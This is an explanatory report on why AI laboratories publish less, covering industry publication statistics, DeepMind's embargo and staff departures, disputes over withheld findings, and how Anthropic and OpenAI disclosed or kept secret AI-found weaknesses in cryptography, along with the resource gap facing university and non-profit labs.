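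In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public release, so a technique under a six-month embargo could be out of date before rivals read about it. The paper would still reach the scientific record, and students and historians lose much less from a delay than competitors do.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, called the change the end of an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another project as important as AlphaFold so readily. DeepMind had already become more guarded in biology. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the program to look for drugs. DeepMind released the code for academic use that November, after many scientists protested.

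### Counting the papers

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how much companies publish. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences held between 2014 and 2024, and checked a random sample of 160 by hand. The share of empirical papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen markedly since.

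Companies could have published more papers each year even as their share fell, if universities increased their output faster. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. "Industry" also covers every kind of company, and a paper counts if it has one industry co-author. A count that broad could easily miss a drop in papers from a handful of frontier laboratories.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten conferences for company funding instead of looking at authors' employers. Company-funded papers made up 4% of the total in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to mention funding, and company researchers may not list their own employer as a funder.

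Both studies place the peak before ChatGPT, so Google's 2023 rule cannot have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest other causes, including cost-cutting and the pandemic, which encouraged researchers to post papers online without waiting for a conference. Both studies end before 2025, so they don't measure the effect of DeepMind's embargo.

Companies may also need conferences less than they used to, because other researchers read their work anyway. Gnewuch and Ruas compared citations of papers published from 2018 to 2022:

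| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding. That comparison is unfair because the threshold for "highly cited" was each group's own h-index, the largest number h for which h papers in the group have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations, while one in the other group needed 893. The median citation counts are a better guide, and the company-funded median is still almost twice the other.

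The type of funding explains little of how often papers are cited. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between the two, which accounts for under 2% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3% they reported. Companies hire already well-known researchers and publish tools that thousands of people cite, such as PyTorch, so their papers would probably attract attention whoever paid for them.

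The papers companies do publish have become more open. Coakley and colleagues recorded whether each paper came with code, data, hardware details and four other things a reader would need to repeat the work. Academic papers did better until 2017, and industry papers have done better since 2018. Over the whole period the two groups were about level, with industry ahead in 200 comparisons and universities ahead in 177. The team suspects that industry papers are now better documented because companies hold back work that gives them an edge and send conferences mainly work they can safely describe in full.

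### What a count of papers misses

The GPT-4 report and "Attention Is All You Need" each count as one publication, but only the second gives enough detail for a competent reader to rebuild the model it describes. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told Albergotti that large companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

Laboratories also publish a great deal outside conferences. Companies usually post system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, on their own websites. OpenAI did the same with its 2026 figures on how often its agents completed research tasks. A study of conference proceedings would not include such documents, and they do not go through a conference's peer review, though they can contain information that researchers badly want.

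A laboratory can publish many results while revealing little about its models. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on about 400 mathematical problems to the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not name the model that wrote them or publish the prompts, although an advisory group of mathematicians had recommended both, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. OpenAI did publish a log of its corrections. Mathematicians can study and use the results, but they learn almost nothing about how to build a system that finds them.

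OpenAI has also been selective about which results it releases. Later that month it released its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but withheld a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists. A committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company should not withhold major scientific discoveries. Asked whether it had more unpublished breakthroughs, he replied, "We do. Of course", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*.

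The companies therefore now publish their models' discoveries freely but disclose little about how they make the models, because discoveries advertise the product and training methods help rivals copy it.

### Has secrecy cost DeepMind its researchers?

If freedom to publish helped companies recruit, taking it away should make it harder to hire and keep people. Tom Hurd, who founded the data company Zeki, believes this has happened at DeepMind. DeepMind now hires about two people for each one it loses, down from twelve in spring 2023. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa; three years later its share was 18.6%. Hurd told Nolan that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules.

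The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Dean announced Google's first restriction in February 2023, and that spring DeepMind was still hiring twelve people for each one it lost. The rule started in Dean's department, and Google did not merge part of that department with DeepMind until April, so the rule's effects may have taken time to spread. But two measurements of the hiring ratio, three years apart, are not enough to separate the effect of the publication rules from other changes in that period.

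If people left DeepMind in order to publish, we would also expect them to have gone to more open laboratories. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Moving to Anthropic might well give a safety researcher more freedom to publish, but not someone who trains large language models, because Anthropic has said it holds back that kind of finding. OpenAI has been secretive about its best models since GPT-4. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6% of its new hires. That difference could reflect the embargo, which restricts their work most, or demand from rivals, who most want to hire them.

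Money more easily explains where the researchers went. Current and former staff told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft had made cash-heavy offers, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise steeply when the companies went public. DeepMind cannot match that, because its staff receive shares in Alphabet, which is already listed. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes DeepMind as the only major AI laboratory not pursuing a stock-market listing. Axios considers this an advantage because Alphabet funds DeepMind, but researchers comparing job offers may consider it a drawback.

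Growth also distorts the hiring ratio. Suppose two laboratories of the same size each lose 100 people in a year. If one hires 200 and the other 2,200, their ratios of hires to departures are 2 to 1 and 22 to 1, although both lose staff at the same rate. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Part of Anthropic's high ratio therefore reflects how fast it is hiring.

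DeepMind's turn towards products is harder to separate from its secrecy, because both followed from the competition with OpenAI. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In June, Fortune (2026) reported a sense that science mattered less at DeepMind than in the years just before ChatGPT. In an August headline, Fortune (2026) blamed the laboratory's troubles on stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left early in the year to start a research company, Ineffable Intelligence. His move suggests a wish for independence more than for a larger salary, though the company is already worth $5.1 billion.

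Some researchers had also left Google while it was publishing openly. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 after the company declined to release their chatbot. By January 2023, before Dean announced the new rule, The Philadelphia Inquirer had described top AI researchers as restless. Shazeer later returned to help lead Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026.

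On this evidence, secrecy was probably an irritant at DeepMind rather than the main reason people left. A better test would compare departure rates between teams whose papers fall under the embargo and similarly paid teams whose papers do not, but nobody outside Google has the records to do it.

### Unwelcome findings

Withholding a finding because it embarrasses the company is more serious than the ordinary business practice of keeping a training method from competitors, since the public and governments rely on the laboratories for much of what they know about AI. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others. They said it had also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

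Such disputes predate the current secrecy. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, worked with outside academics on a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google's managers objected to it, and both women lost their jobs within a few months. Tech Brew (2023) reports that Google fired them, but the company has always said that Gebru resigned. Dean said the paper had not met Google's standards for publication. Google was publishing hundreds of AI papers at the time, so a company can publish a lot of research and still object to papers it dislikes.

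Several people at OpenAI have complained of pressure over what they publish. In 2023 Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, over an academic paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the governance of future AI systems, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 and said it had become hard to publish on every important topic. He accepted that a company could reasonably set some limits, but thought OpenAI's were too tight. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

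The most detailed complaint concerns economic research. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the research team was torn between serious analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing on harms such as job losses and preferred positive results, including a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises WIRED's account.

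OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist and that the team's rigorous analysis covered both benefits and disruption. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects. But according to Futurism's *Closed Book*, he argued that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish, because people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes of the AI it puts into the world.

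Friedlander's answer does not rebut the main accusation, because a larger team can still publish selectively. But none of these accounts identifies a finished economics paper that OpenAI blocked, which weakens the critics' case. OpenAI does release some unflattering numbers, such as its agents' 25% success rate at writing code to serve models, but technical failures of that kind are much less awkward for the company than a forecast of mass unemployment. Gloomy findings can also serve a company's interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could eliminate many office jobs, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

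Outside evaluators are one way around the problem, if they can publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to release their key findings without editorial control, and within days OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence. Yet as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside them could publish, according to sources in a Reuters report that The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

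Anthropic answered that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. This disclosure matters because an evaluator may need the details a laboratory most wants to protect, such as how it trains and monitors a model, to explain why the model is dangerous.

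## When do laboratories withhold research because it could be dangerous?

Laboratories sometimes withhold a finding because they think publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. For years their policies on this mostly addressed dangers nobody had yet seen. In 2026 AI models began to find flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps banking, messaging and much else on the internet private. Anthropic published some of these findings in full, but it and OpenAI are keeping others secret.

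### When publication helps attackers

People who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether AI researchers could safely do the same. OpenAI had recently delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

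Those arguments work for software because flaws are usually quick and inexpensive to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does little to protect users.

Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Some knowledge, such as the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, has hardly any defensive use.

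Shevlane and Dafoe offer questions for researchers to ask before publishing. Would attackers discover the finding anyway, and could they use it? Do defenders already know about the problem? Does a fix exist, and how hard would it be to get everyone to adopt it? Publication most helps attackers of middling ability, who could apply a method but could not have invented it.

A laboratory can publish some parts of a project and withhold others, because an insight mainly helps skilled groups, while working code helps people who could not have written it. For example, the laboratory can publish a warning but withhold the method.

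Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people will keep recognising each other by voice. But their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the benefits of publishing for science, the economy and public oversight, so publishing a paper can be justified even if it harms security.

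Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defence that another group will soon publish the same result. Their advice is good if the field can coordinate, but a laboratory protects nobody by withholding a result that its rivals publish.

### Early policies

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less in future, though it was publishing most of its research at the time. It also expected to share more work on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI did become more secretive, but its chief scientist said this was mainly for competitive reasons.

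In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, decided to keep new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI worried that its ideas might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also thought its researchers would work more freely if they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share. In late 2020 MIRI announced that the research behind this policy had made less progress than it had hoped, and it later turned to policy and public communication. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to judge why it had fallen short or to learn much from it.

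Anthropic applied a narrower rule to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. Shevlane and Dafoe's test does not settle whether this rule was wise, because Anthropic feared a faster race to develop AI rather than an attack. By 2024 Anthropic cited competition as its reason for withholding such research.

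Institutions that serve the whole field put more emphasis on considering the consequences of research than on keeping it secret. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, issued six recommendations. It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work, managers to review those consequences early and praise staff who identified harms, and conferences to consider consequences in peer review. It did not set a rule for deciding which results to withhold.

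In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors report, among many other things, whether they have discussed negative effects on society. Answering no is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. The checklist is still in use, and later versions also cover safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse.

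The checklist may have encouraged some researchers to think about misuse, but it can do little to keep a dangerous result secret. Authors fill it in after they have done the work, and often after they have posted the paper online. It also does not cover what laboratories publish on their own websites.

### The cryptography papers that Anthropic published

The first case disclosed in 2026 closely resembled an ordinary software flaw. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American government's selection process the next day. Nobody had to replace any equipment, since HAWK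 was only a candidate.

HAWK was meant to be one of the new post-quantum codes, which are designed to resist both future quantum computers and ordinary ones, and which governments and companies are now adopting. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after Anthropic's announcement, thought this was about the best possible time for AI to become good at codebreaking. A weak design is much easier to discard before it is widely adopted.

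On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points. To break a lattice scheme, an attacker roughly has to find the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions and extremely hard in hundreds. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the schemes more efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit.

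An unreleased Claude model found a way to exploit that pattern with a quantum computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that a problem of size n takes roughly n raised to some power of log n steps. This worries cryptographers because larger keys add much less protection against such an attack than designers had assumed. As a simplified example, suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the work of the exponential attack by 2¹⁰²⁴, but the quasi-polynomial attack goes from 2¹⁰⁰ steps to 2¹²¹, an increase of only about two million times.

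The algorithm is useless at the sizes people use today. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three researchers who had reviewed the paper said the algorithm would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of such a machine. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Anthropic had shared the results on November 16 with several cryptographers, who then helped form the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day as the papers. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum codes, to use the highest security level they could support and to combine codes based on different mathematics. It also said that Anthropic's other results strengthened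 the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer openings.

These papers comfortably pass Shevlane and Dafoe's test. They gave attackers nothing usable and showed designers which kind of lattice to trust less before most organisations had finished switching. CIRG predicts that someone will improve the attack soon, so publication may help a future codebreaker. But it also lets defenders follow those improvements, and no existing quantum computer comes close to being able to run the attack.

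During the two weeks of secrecy before publication, rumours spread that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. Charles Hoskinson, who knew the main paper's title from a briefing, posted a hash of it, a string of characters that does not reveal the title but lets anyone check a guess. Another person used Gemini and Claude Fable to generate guesses until one matched. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners.

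Kobeissi had a point. Experts could reasonably take two weeks to check such a result, but Anthropic could have said much earlier that the result posed no practical threat to systems in use. Doing so would have given attackers almost no help. Other critics called the whole delay needless. The blogger thezvi replies in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that these critics wrongly took one harmless paper as proof that the laboratories had found nothing more serious.

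### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

On December 2 the US National Security Agency, which protects American government systems and breaks foreign codes, urged government agencies to upgrade their encryption faster and referred to new discoveries by AI companies. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The post-quantum standards do not have these flaws, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

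The companies told the US government about the discoveries first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check the mathematics. But Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

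VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks with the government had been under way since the summer and that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. By his account, the laboratories had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The American standards agency finalised a fix, its first post-quantum standards, in 2024. Getting everyone to adopt it will take years because many devices and applications carry their own cryptography, and organisations must update each one separately. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own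 systems by mid-2027.

Even a completed upgrade will not protect messages that someone copied under the old encryption. Spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warned in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Publishing the method now would therefore favour attackers. Most defenders do not need it, because the remedy is to install existing standards. The warning is useful because it gives them a reason to hurry, and the companies were right to publish it without the method. But operators with thousands of systems to replace would like to know which algorithm is weakest, and the companies have not told them publicly. Defensive measures may also give attackers clues. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used form of encryption, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has identified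 it as the problem.

The findings will probably not stay secret until the upgrade is finished. At least two laboratories found weaknesses independently, so others with similar models may do the same. The best open-weight models trail public closed ones by only a few months, though the unreleased models used to make these discoveries are further ahead. Someone could also steal the findings. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies' security can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states.

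That weakens the case for keeping methods secret from China or Russia more than the case for keeping them secret from criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many others could use a published method that they could not discover or steal. It also matters that both companies are withholding their methods, since either could have made the other's secrecy pointless by publishing.

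### Should the research itself slow down?

The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every laboratory agreed to pause.

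The companies did not mention the request in their joint statement. They wrote that they test their models' codebreaking abilities before release, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. But a company could keep testing new models for dangerous abilities while pausing the search for better attacks, so the statement does not establish whether the companies have paused that search.

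The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for helping to lay the foundations of modern cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that a pause would stop friendly experts from trying while hostile ones carried on. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in confidence in the field, though her argument does not depend on that interest.

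The best reply to her is the NSA's reported fear of theft. Nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed, and turning a weakness into a practical attack may take computing power that only a few organisations have. A pause could give defenders most of a year if foreign laboratories are a year behind, but if they are only a few weeks behind, it would mainly leave defenders ignorant of what their enemies know.

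On balance, Goldwasser is right about an open-ended pause. The first discoveries led to a warning that prompted many organisations to bring their plans forward, and later ones could show which systems to replace first. Research that looks for weak systems is much more useful for defence than research that turns a known weakness into an attack that needs few resources. The NSA's proposal to confine the work to a small team makes more sense for research on such attacks, particularly while the companies' security remains poor. But the NSA has an interest in breaking foreign codes, which may give it a reason to prefer secrecy, so it should not be the only outside body that decides what the public learns.

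### Is safety an excuse for commercial secrecy?

A laboratory that withholds its training methods may sincerely worry about misuse, but withholding them also keeps them from competitors. Since either motive would lead to the same policy, the laboratory can mention only the more flattering one. Anthropic's shift from citing the pace of AI to citing competition shows how easily a laboratory can change its stated reason without changing its policy.

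The cryptographic weaknesses are a more convincing case of withholding for safety. Neither company could openly sell an attack on the internet's encryption, and publishing a proof would have earned the researchers a great deal of credit. But the announcement had some commercial value, because it advertised the power of unreleased models without letting anyone test them, shortly after Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Withholding the dates is also harder to justify than withholding the methods. Publishing the dates would reveal little about how to carry out an attack, but it would let outsiders check the claim that the companies reported the flaws "promptly", and would show rivals how fast each company was progressing.

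How a laboratory handles a withheld finding is better evidence of its motive than its statements. If it fears misuse, we would expect it to tell the people who can fix the problem, including competitors who run vulnerable systems, and to publish once they have fixed it. Google's 2023 rule, which delayed papers until the research had gone into products, followed a commercial timetable. A laboratory could also commit in advance to conditions for release and let an independent reviewer check whether it had met them. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account for their projects, and a reviewer with full access could preserve some of that accountability when publication is too dangerous. Two members of Congress have asked for a classified briefing with both companies, which would be a small step toward outside review.

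CIRG has asked the laboratories to report which codes they tried and failed to break with their models, and how much effort they put into each. Those results would help defenders decide which codes to trust and would be of little use to attackers, but competitors could learn something from them about a laboratory's models and budget. Responses to this request would reveal more about the laboratories' motives, because a refusal would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

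## What role is left to university and non-profit laboratories?

University and non-profit laboratories still write most of the published research on AI models, but very few can train a large one. They mostly study models that companies supply, build smaller ones that anyone can examine in full, and test what others have made. In 2026 they also began to check and explain discoveries made by companies' unreleased models.

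### The gap in computing power

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, measured how much hardware ordinary research uses by collecting 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. This is probably an underestimate, since only about one paper in six stated a number, and 46% of the surveyed authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than they reported.

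Four GPUs are enough to test a model or retrain a small one, but far too few to pretrain a large one. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model family from a university in Abu Dhabi, uses about 23.6 billion weights for each token and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Four Nvidia A100 chips, the type Hao and colleagues found most often, would need about 135 years to do that at 40% of their top speed.

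Only 13% of the papers focused on pretraining, while about half studied how to use finished models and 36% studied further training. Researchers worked most often with Meta's open-weight Llama models, so much of this research depended on a company's decision to publish weights. A group with four GPUs cannot repeat a company's training run or check whether its findings from a small model hold in a frontier model.

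Hao and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that using more computing power makes a paper more likely to be accepted at a top conference. They compared accepted papers at one conference, ICLR, with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones, and the two groups had used very similar amounts of computing power. Papers that used more were cited more, but that may be because well-equipped laboratories also tend to be famous. A lack of hardware seems to limit the questions a group can study more than its chances of being published.

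Non-profits with rich backers struggle too. Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of Ai2, the Seattle institute behind the OLMo models, left early in 2026 to pursue research at the largest scale. The chair of Ai2's board told GeekWire that such work was "really hard" to do inside a non-profit. Farhadi and several colleagues went to Microsoft. People who spoke to GeekWire expected Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation, to favour practical uses of AI over open general-purpose models. The foundation said Ai2's mission had not changed.

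Ai2 still has a five-year, $152 million project, backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, roughly one four-thousandth of what Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. A year's funding would cover several final training runs as cheap as DeepSeek's for V3, but the final run is only part of the cost of developing a model.

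### Do companies and universities still write papers together?

Academics can get around the gap by working with a company. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined about 127,000 AI manuscripts posted on arXiv from 2021 to 2025. A language model labelled each one as academic, industrial or joint. The model could not classify about a third, so the researchers checked a sample of those by hand and divided the rest among the categories in the same proportions. After this adjustment, joint papers made up 25% to 28% of the total every year.

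Teams grew over the same period, from an average of 4.4 authors to 5.5, and a larger team is more likely to include both kinds of author by chance. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore built a "normalized collaboration index". Let p_A be the share of all authors who are academics and p_I the share who work for companies. If a paper with k authors drew them at random, the chance that it would include at least one of each is:

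P(k) = 1 − (1 − p_A)^k − (1 − p_I)^k + (1 − p_A − p_I)^k

The formula subtracts the chance of a team with no academics and the chance of a team with no company authors, then adds back the chance of a team with neither, which was subtracted twice. The average of P(k) over a month's papers is the share of joint papers expected if authors mixed at random. The index is the actual share divided by the expected share, so a value of 1 means authors mix as if at random.

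The study's data imply that about 72% of authors were academics and 28% worked for companies. If authors were grouped at random, about 80% of five-author papers (1 − 0.28⁵ − 0.72⁵) would be joint, with both academic and company authors. If 20% of such papers were actually joint, the index would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The monthly values mostly fell between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after adjusting for unlabelled papers.

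Maganur and Kejriwal read these low values as a sign that something suppresses collaboration. But random mixing is a very demanding standard, because people usually write papers with colleagues at their own institution. Authors from two neighbouring universities would probably score well below 1 as well. The method also assumes that half the authors of every joint paper work for companies, which may set the expected share too high. The trend is more informative than the level, and it was flat, with companies and universities working together about as much in 2025 as before ChatGPT.

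Most joint work between companies and universities also comes from outside the American frontier laboratories. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) found 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 from the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2010 and 2023. Their share peaked around 2020. Microsoft's research laboratory in China took part in 612, Alibaba in 544 and Google in 57, though Google may publish more of its joint work at other conferences. Eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese. About 80% of the joint papers had an academic as first author, who in this field usually does most of the writing.

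### How funding is linked to the choice of model

Many scientists now use AI models without working with the companies that make them. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) studied 104,226 papers that cited at least one of 590 models. In computer science, the share of these papers with a company author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025. Maganur and Kejriwal's figure stayed steady, but it comes from a different sample, so the two results are compatible. After ChatGPT, many researchers with no ties to industry started citing these models, which would lower the share even if company authors published as much as before.

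Scientists' choice of model is linked to how their work is funded. Among papers with no identified funding, about 82% relied mainly on an open-weight model. Trišović and Sivaloganathan compared papers from the same field and year and found that this share was 5.0 percentage points higher with public funding and 1.1 points higher with donated hardware or time on shared supercomputers. It was 3.8 points lower when a company had given the researchers credits for its cloud or API. A likely reason is that a GPU can run any model a researcher can download, whereas credits buy only what one company sells.

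These are associations, and the result for credits is fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. The gap halves after adjusting for model size, and among papers with complete data on authors' countries it shrinks to 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The link with public funding also weakens under these checks but remains.

OpenAI is now expanding this kind of support. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announces free use of the company's frontier models for 100,000 academics. These researchers will get far better models than they could run themselves, but they will not be able to inspect the models, and nobody will be able to repeat their experiments exactly once OpenAI retires the model they used.

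### Models that outsiders can study in full

A few universities and non-profits build models mainly so that other people can study them. K2-Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is the most complete recent example. It consists of six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. Along with the final weights, the institute released several things that most companies hold back even when they publish weights:

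- 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data
- the programs that produced the synthetic part of that data, and others that regenerate the data for later training stages
- 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training
- logs of 58 training runs
- 17 collections of code, covering data preparation, training, reinforcement learning and testing

MBZUAI (2026) called the models fully open when it launched them on September 3, but the download page for one of them, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, had only the final weights and a promise to release the rest later. The technical report that followed in November links to the data, code and checkpoints.

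With these materials, researchers can run experiments that would be impossible with the final weights alone. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the data. One of the four, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about a seventh as many weights per token as an ordinary model of similar size but scores nearly as well. Researchers can also take a checkpoint from the middle of training, change one thing and continue training to see what difference it makes. For groups with little hardware, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* offers five much smaller models for the same purpose, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 says outsiders have already used its open models to trace where reasoning abilities come from and to find gaps in medical knowledge.

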